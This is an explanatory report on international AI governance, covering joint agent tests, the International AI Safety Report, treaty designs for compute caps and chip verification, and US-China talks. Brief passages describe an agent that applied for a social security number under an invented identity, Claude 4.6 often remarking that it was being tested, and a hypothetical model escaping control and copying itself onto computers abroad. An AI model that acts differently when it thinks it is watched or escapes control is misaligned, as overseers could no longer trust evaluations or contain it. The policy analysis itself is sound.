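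Those rates reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some of the vaguer tasks, could not work the tools. In English, agents made execution errors on about 30% of the harmless tasks. The results came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Some agents also realised that they were in a simulation. One applied for a social security number under an invented identity, then advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly.

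The two judge models did badly too. They disagreed with the human graders on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. One task involved a request to move money out of stolen accounts, which the judges classed as harmless. Seah and colleagues say they mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and the exercise succeeded in that because it gave governments good reason not to leave the grading to another model.

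*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran and scored them with its own tools. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented role in running models either, so money alone doesn't explain the division of labour. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya was the only member where one of these languages is widely spoken, and it ran no models.

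In November 2026, sixteen months after the third joint test, Adan and colleagues reported that they had found no further one. The Network still produces guidance, but it has apparently stopped publishing the joint exercises that would show whether members can apply that guidance and get the same answer.

### Reports by scientists

The governments that met at Bletchley Park asked for what became the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 30 people write it. Outside specialists review the early drafts, and a later draft goes to academics, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the reviewers in 2026. The writers decide which comments to accept.

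A government can therefore object to a finding but can't remove it. Governments have more power over the UN's climate assessments, whose summaries they approve line by line. The disadvantage is that no government has to endorse the AI report. Bengio and colleagues state that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The report's secretariat is also partly based in the UK AI Security Institute, which leaves it vulnerable to a change in UK government policy.

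American support has already weakened. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, worked on the May 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition names 29 countries that nominated experts to its panel, including China but not the United States. Many of the writers work at American universities, so the report still draws on American science.

The Singapore Consensus, a companion document, lists research priorities. In May 2026, Singapore brought together more than 100 contributors from 13 countries to update the 2025 version. Its 14-member steering committee includes Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. The contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of several governments' testing institutes. The list includes no American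 government body.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that some safety research brings little competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information, because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Similarly, a serious AI incident in one country could put people off the technology everywhere. Developers and countries therefore have "areas of mutual interest", in which they lose little by sharing what they learn.

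### What rivals can safely share

Deciding which research falls into those areas is difficult. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether cooperating on each of four candidates could speed up AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage. They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Research area | What rivals might share | What could go wrong |
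|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or one side plants a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an incident, or standards for protecting model weights | Countries bend the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests, or computers for safety research | Someone uses the computers to build more capable models, or plants a hidden weakness |
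| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased content | Testers reveal how to bring out dangerous abilities, or where national infrastructure is weak |

Verification suits international cooperation because it can be limited to confirming what a country has already declared. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols also suit cooperation because they mostly record what everyone already knows.

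Evaluations are riskier because measuring an ability can help someone improve it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A good test of skill at cyberattacks would also make it easier for a hostile government to track its own progress.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite this analysis when they include "risk evaluations" among the areas of mutual interest, but they are more optimistic than the analysis is. Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could share some evaluations, mainly those that don't involve national security. Governments most need to test frontier models on weapons and hacking, and they have the most reason to keep those tests to themselves.

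Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure" as a way round this. Testers would publish their aims and methods and hold back sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons or details of successful jailbreaks. This is sensible among allies, who can show each other the rest in private. It would help the United States and China less, since each would have to take the other's most important results on trust.

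### Testing without authority

Critics can also object that the institutes depend on the companies they test. Developers decide who gets access to an unreleased model and in what form, and an institute that embarrasses a developer may worry about losing access to its later models. Adan and colleagues add that many rigorous audits require more than typing in questions and reading the answers. The second joint test avoided these access problems by using models that anyone could download, but those were not the most capable models at the time.

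Most institutes can't block a release either, so a developer can release a model even after one of them reports a worrying result. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception because it also enforces the AI Act.

Supporters can fairly answer the second point by saying that governments can stop a model but may do so without good evidence. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic disputed that the danger was new, and outsiders had no agreed test to check the claim. A shared method could have quickly shown who was right, though it would not have given anyone the authority to overrule the order.

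Supporters have a weaker answer on access. They can say that a legislature may later compel developers to give access to their models, and that the testing methods will be ready when it does. This is plausible, but until then the institutes would still depend on the companies for access.

Waiting is the most serious danger in putting science first, because there will always be more to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that hold out for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The Singapore Consensus, although its subject is research, acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Another joint test would not fix the problem its contributors see with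 sexual abuse images of children, for instance, where they consider the science comparatively mature but say common standards and adoption are missing.

For other dangers, the science is missing. When the research group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output so often included remarks that it was probably being tested that the group couldn't reliably conclude how it would behave outside a test. A law requiring models to pass that test would have achieved very little. So there is a good case for doing the science first when nobody knows how to measure a danger, but a poor one when developers already know what to do and some don't do it.

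It also depends on including the right governments. The Network includes the United States but not China, while the International AI Safety Report has a Chinese nominee but apparently no American one. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains no tests. Three years after Bletchley Park, none of these bodies gives American and Chinese officials a place to compare results on the same model. They could most safely begin with verification. The Singapore Consensus gives priority to hardware that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. Such hardware would be most valuable if the two governments had a substantive agreement to verify.

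## The case for a binding agreement between rival powers

Neither the United States nor China has accepted any international limit on how capable its AI models may become. Some researchers think only an agreement that binds both countries can reduce the gravest risks, above all the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. They don't object to codes of conduct, UN panels or joint tests, but none of these stops a developer from training a more dangerous model. Neither government is likely to stop its own developers while it expects the other's to continue.

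The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

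They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries didn't, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two powers to lead a coalition of nearly every country, offering members access to AI infrastructure and threatening sanctions against countries that don't join.

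This argument assumes, first, that frontier development is dangerous enough to justify giving up large benefits and, second, that fear of rivals is a main reason it continues. People in the industry support the second premise. Elon Musk, for example, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen with or without him. The first premise is much more contested, and people who doubt it may still want a milder agreement than the one Scher and colleagues propose.

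In 2023, Ho and colleagues sorted possible institutions into four types. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the UN's panel now tries to do. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers the computers and AI models they need. Only the governance organization would constrain anyone. Ho and colleagues thought it would struggle to give countries a reason to join and to keep its standards up to date.

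Most later proposals for constraining rival powers involve an agency that certifies national rules, a joint project to build frontier models, or a treaty that limits or halts development.

### An agency with chips as the reward

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, models his plan on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would work in three steps:

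1. Each government makes its own developers give notice before training a model with more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations, secure their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might later have to approve such training in advance.
2. An International AI Agency checks that these national regimes meet a common standard. It would grow out of the existing network of testing institutes and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centres.
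3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with a certified regime may import the most advanced AI chips. Each chip has an entry in a registry, and auditors make random checks that it is where its owner says it is.

The attraction is that a country gets something for submitting to oversight. The agency would also promote research and share benefits.

Access to chips is a good incentive for countries that have to import them, but a weaker one for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. American companies design the leading chips and American allies make them, so the United States has little to fear from losing its certificate. China is trying to make its own. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Chinese buyers had ordered few of the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can license, because China was building its own chip industry. He thought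 that industry was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, access to chips still gives Washington some bargaining power, but that power will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

### A joint project

Belfield also describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models at heavily secured sites. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Few companies or states could afford that alone. He argues that a shared project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or country.

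China would not be a member. Belfield's plan starts with a pilot, then expands it and absorbs the remaining projects, and seeks agreements with adversaries only in the last phase. Beijing could easily take the early phases as preparation for a faster race. But if the project ever reached the last phase, the two sides would have one American-led programme to inspect instead of several competing companies.

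A joint project between both powers would deal with the rivalry directly. Scher and colleagues reject this too, because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligent system share human values. The partners might avoid racing each other and still build something they couldn't control.

### A treaty that halts development

By 2023, researchers were drafting treaties to stop frontier development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a global moratorium on dangerous development and borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

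Scher and colleagues would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of the level where Belfield wanted extra scrutiny to begin. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so no company could legally train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be worse than setting it too low.

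A cap on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^24 operations using only 10^22 after about four years at the lower rate, or little more than one year at the higher rate. For this reason, the treaty would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

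An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could add other powerful states later. Members would enforce the ban with sanctions and visa restrictions and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project. The halt might last for decades.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and investors would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and they set out stages governments could follow to reach the full agreement.

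### What inspectors would count

Verification is the hardest part of any of these designs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide it into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and stopping the misuse of chips already under supervision. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to stopping misuse, but their analysis suggests that the search for undeclared chips will fail first.

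New chips are the easiest to count, because very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. Inspectors at these companies could track every chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production.

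Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings. But it was looking for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find many more.

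Satellites can help find data centres, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. They are reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 such chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Satellites are therefore reliable only for sites with more than about 600 times that number of chips.

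Ten thousand H100s running at half their rated speed would reach the banned 10^24 operations in roughly two and a half days. A thousand of them, in a building that might well go unnoticed in satellite images, would take just over three weeks. A secret run of that size would achieve little today, since anyone can download stronger models, but it would become more worrying as algorithms improved.

Inspectors could supervise training inside a declared data centre fairly well. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Chip developers could also build in devices that report what a chip is doing. Some of these methods are still unproven, but if inspectors didn't trust them, they could ask for the power to be cut and then check that the machines stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider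 this technically sufficient, but they did not assess whether governments or companies would accept it.

### Looking for forbidden research

Research is much easier to hide than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new algorithms used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these algorithms with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The proposed treaty would leave such experiments unmonitored because they fall below its 16-chip limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

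Inspectors would have some advantages. Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so a serious project eventually needs more chips. Scher also thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and that most would probably stop if the work became a crime. He guesses informally that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

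Scher lists 28 methods of detecting violations by a secret government project, a known company, or a rogue academic or small group. Whistleblowers come first among the ways of finding secret projects, and he suggests rewarding them and offering asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could interview researchers, work full time inside AI companies or have an AI system check the companies' code. Scher warns that some methods aren't ready and others may turn out to be undesirable.

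Automation could weaken all of this. AI companies are trying to hand more of their research to AI systems, and a government can't interview every copy of a program. One advantage, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Barnett is more worried, because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so an AI system could keep doing research using hardware that inspectors would struggle to find.

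The designs differ on who would carry out inspections. Belfield would give the job to an international agency. Scher and colleagues want a technical body to coordinate inspections, but they also expect the United States and China to gather their own evidence. Arms-control treaties since the 1970s have allowed this and have barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of verification.

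### An agreement with a clock

Even a well-verified pause could become harder to keep up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of two rival countries, explains why. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has learned:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

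At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's knowledge. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

Suppose both countries pause but keep installing chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months and research speeds up with its square root. After two years, each country has 16 times as much computing power and could do research four times as fast. A follower that started cheating then would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so both sides would need more monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring would cost more than at least one country gained from the agreement, and that country would have no reason to stay.

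In Gan's main example this happens when the time left to respond falls below 6.9 months. The date depends heavily on what monitoring costs and on whether both countries keep doing safety research:

| Assumption | How long both countries gain from cooperating |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
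| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

These numbers illustrate a scenario rather than forecast one. Gan takes several of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. The value each country places on the possible outcomes is his own assumption, and he counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the military secrets that monitoring might reveal. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it is a problem for the AI Futures Project's own plan, in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035.

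The time available is also shorter when rivals are well matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A treaty could extend that time by limiting the growth in computing power. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including one by Scher and colleagues, would cap chip production.

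Barnett asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they try. He identifies 15 ways, including the spread of chips, training across many small sites and the refusal of inspections. He considers five almost impossible to reverse. One is further progress in algorithms, since nobody can withdraw a better method once it is known. Another is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. The weights of today's largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, so a government could delete every copy of such a model and still be unable to prove it. Barnett recommends acting early because it may become too late without anyone knowing.

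### How an agreement would end

Before joining an agreement, governments will want to know how they can leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight international agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover what happens when one country wants to leave early.

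Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used in training, and considers the conditions under which they might raise the cap. A good condition would track the real level of danger, leave countries enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks these criteria in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

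These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it could arrive before AI is safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the agreement in force until there is an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. That condition is tied more closely to safety, but a government might disagree with the experts and resent being bound by their judgment.

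Finke recommends combining the two. The halt would last for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for resuming development. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built out a frontier data centre, so the signatories would have a chance to respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, and Finke accepts that it would have to change if construction became quicker.

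### Where the nuclear comparison works

Supporters often compare AI chips to enriched uranium. Both are scarce physical ingredients that take enormous industrial effort to produce, and governments can count them. Chips are easier to control in one respect. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

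Nuclear and chemical treaties also show that states will accept intrusive checks when they are frightened enough. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. But no country has ever used that right, which suggests that governments find it hard to accuse one another formally.

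The comparison fails in other ways. The IAEA has for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a country needs for a bomb, but the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Unlike plutonium, a model can be copied. Uranium enrichment is a specialised business, while the chips used to train frontier models are also used to answer customers' questions and help discover drugs, so shutting them down would hurt far more people.

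An "IAEA for AI" with the same inspection rules as the IAEA would also be strictest with countries that have no frontier developers. The IAEA's strictest routine inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, including the United States and China, let it inspect only what they choose to offer.

The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are therefore a better model for the central bargain. The two rivals counted each other's missiles for decades without trusting each other. But that was easier than inspecting AI development would be, because missiles and their silos are large and neither side had to inspect the other's most profitable companies.

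### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks are at a much earlier stage than any of these designs. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times (2026) described Chinese state media and commentators who thought that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and who expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

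The first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text, quoted beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still uses "AI".

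The channel has more serious gaps than its name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American model escaped its developer's control and started copying itself onto computers in Shanghai. A warning would be useful, but an official might hesitate to send one without knowing who would read it or whether Beijing would treat it as an admission of guilt.

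Bessent set out wider aims in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would begin to make up for China's absence from the network of testing institutes.

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it. Three days earlier his government had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

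Bessent said the leaders at the meeting also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, a result he called very important. The scope is somewhat unclear, because he spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A missile defence system that fires automatically might break the broad version and comply with the narrow one. Neither version comes with a means of verification, and it is hard to imagine one that would show whether an officer had considered a decision or just pressed a button.

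So far the two governments have agreed to exchange information and have made a political promise about military use, but they have accepted no limits on training, release or computing power. China still treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in September, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

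Supporters of a treaty can take some encouragement from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the same summer. But they didn't limit their long-range missiles until nine years later, in 1972, and that is a very long time in AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Cheating, secrets and power

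The obvious objection to an agreement is that each side would gain by cheating. In Gan's model, each country does have a reason to advance in secret, and a race in which neither trusts the other remains a stable outcome even when a treaty is available. But cheating helps a country only if it succeeds before the other side finds out and restarts its own programme. Good monitoring can make it unlikely that cheating succeeds in time, and neither country gains from winning a race to a system it can't control.

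That last point depends on what leaders believe. A president has a strong reason to keep the treaty if he or she expects superintelligence to endanger everyone, and to break it if he or she expects it to bring lasting military superiority. Supporters of a halt need Washington to hold the first view, but Bessent expressed nearly the opposite in November when he said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

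Even an honest government may refuse inspections, because the evidence that would prove a military data centre harmless might also show a rival how to attack it. Barnett expects some states to keep such sites out of any tracking scheme, and some may stockpile chips before a ban takes effect. Supporters answer that inspectors don't need to see everything, since an AI system could search a company's code and report only whether it had found forbidden research. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody had fooled it. There may be no good option for military sites except to leave some out and accept a less certain agreement.

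A third worry is the power of whoever enforces the rules. Two governments would decide which research is legal everywhere and could shut down data centres in countries that had no vote on the council. Some of Scher's 28 methods, such as monitoring software on researchers' devices, sting operations and lie detectors, would be useful to any government that wanted to silence scientists. Barbados already complains that it has no say over American companies, and it might have no say over an American and Chinese council either.

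Scher and colleagues acknowledge the authoritarian risk but consider it smaller than the risk on the current path, where a few companies or one government could end up controlling superintelligence. They add that the council could admit more members. Rivalry between the two founders would also offer some protection, since each could expose the other's abuses. But it wouldn't prevent abuses that suited both, so courts or other governments would need a way to challenge the council's decisions.

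Finally, a treaty might make people feel safer than they are. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. That convention has no inspections, but a treaty with inspections can also give false assurance. Iraq accepted the IAEA's checks on its declared nuclear sites while working towards a bomb elsewhere, and inspectors discovered how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

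The IAEA responded to Iraq by seeking wider access, and defenders of an AI treaty can argue that its inspectors would learn in the same way, though they might have less time. It would be safer to work out in advance how small a hidden site must be to escape each method of detection, which is the kind of limit Koopmanschap and Barten try to identify, so that governments at least know what inspectors could miss. On present evidence, governments could probably verify a register of new chips and a limit on very large training runs in declared data centres, but they could not yet verify a worldwide ban on research. A chip register would be worth having even before a treaty exists, because each year without a register leaves more chips that inspectors would later have to find.

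## The case for national rules first

The United States could require Nvidia to register every advanced chip it sells, and it would not need any other government's consent. A treaty with the same effect would need China's signature, inspectors and probably years of talks. People who want national rules first think being able to act quickly and alone matters more than a treaty's wider reach. Few of them reject every international agreement, and some hope a good domestic law will lead to one, but they would not wait for it.

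JD Vance, the US vice-president, and Senator Bernie Sanders both want Washington to act without waiting for other countries, but for very different reasons. Vance thinks governments worry too much about AI safety, while Sanders would imprison people for building superintelligence.

### Only governments can enforce a rule

An unwilling company obeys a rule only if somebody can punish it for refusing. National governments have courts, prosecutors and customs officers to do this, which the G7 and the UN lack. Even a treaty applies to companies only through domestic law, so a country could start by passing that law.

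National rules are also more accountable to voters, who can remove a government that regulates AI badly but not a UN committee. In September 2025 the US government argued that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should control their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

The premises are sound, but they don't settle whether the national law or the international standard should come first. The EU isn't a state either, yet its Commission can fine AI developers because 27 governments gave it that power.

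National rules can also disappear quickly, whereas leaving a treaty usually takes months of notice. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement.

### Several experiments instead of one standard

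Experts disagree about what a good rule for frontier AI would be. Lawmakers can choose which models to regulate by the computing power used in training, by their tested abilities or by the size of the developer, and nobody has shown which works best. A world standard written now would probably be wrong in places, and nearly 200 governments would have to agree to correct it. If jurisdictions try different laws first, others can copy whichever works.

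The best-known version of this argument comes from Louis Brandeis, a US Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1932 that a single American state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Defenders of state AI laws make the same case today, often against their own federal government. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban, as Common Dreams recounts. That December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration defends each country's right to choose its own rules but is much less willing to let states such as California choose theirs.

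Some results can already be compared. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Gomez and colleagues of incident reporting under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The two laws use different categories of harm. The study also found three omissions: no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Another legislature could now require near-miss reports and see whether they help.

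Brandeis's condition was that a state's experiment not endanger the rest of the country. That is hard to meet with AI, because an open-weight model released under one country's failed rules can be used in every other country. Governments also learn little from an experiment unless they measure the result. To compare their laws, they have to count incidents in the same way, so the argument for varied duties also supports shared definitions.

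### Distrust of global bodies

The Trump administration objects to international bodies more directly in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the administration complains that many of them promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly influences them.

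The worry about rivals has some basis. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping facial-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt. The slowness of international talks is easier to show, since governments at the UN took more than 21 months just to arrange a discussion. Schwab and colleagues report that the think tank Chatham House expects meaningful global coordination to become feasible only after an AI crisis has crossed borders. If so, only national laws will be available before that crisis.

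But national governments have the same faults. The European Commission could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. Companies find it easier to lobby one capital than 190. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, until recently Nvidia's chief executive, played an outsized role in shaping White House policy on China and AI. Nvidia sells the chips that this policy restricts. Vance himself warned in Paris that when a big company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would protect the public or the company.

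Staying away also does little to reduce a rival's influence. If American engineers leave a standards committee, Chinese engineers still attend, and other countries may adopt the standards they write.

### A lead worth keeping

If the United States agreed to slow down and China secretly carried on, the first dangerously capable model might be Chinese, and American officials would have no say in how its developer tested it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States needs a healthy lead partly so that it can slow down and get safety right at the critical moment. Scott Bessent made a blunter version of this argument when he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

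This argument holds only if the leader is more careful than its rival, the rival is likely to cheat, and the leader uses some of its lead for safety work. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind on Raschka's measure, so an American developer could delay a release by roughly that long for extra tests before its rival caught up.

The last condition is the weakest. A three-month lead protects nobody if the government believes every week of delay helps China, and American officials have said much more about extending the lead than about using it to slow down. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, and if both governments act on it, neither will slow down.

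### From Paris to Shenzhen

Since early 2025 the US government has based its case for national rules mainly on sovereignty, distrust of the UN and national advantage. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He added that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies.

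On 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He still wanted American AI to become the global benchmark. CSIS explains that the administration hopes other countries will adopt American standards by buying American chips and models. Those countries would have no vote on the standards, so a government that disliked them would have to buy elsewhere.

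Supporters saw the speech as a defence of self-government. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised it for making clear that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. Axios (2025) was less positive, concluding that the United States might be missing from any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. He said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States then endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration. It also belongs to the network of government testers and has agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In practice, Washington has refused a central authority but continues to cooperate where it keeps control.

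Trump's speech in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 may have gone further, but news agencies differ on one word. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, has "globalist regulation" in the same sentence. The first wording would cover a strict law passed by Congress, while the second would cover only rules from abroad.

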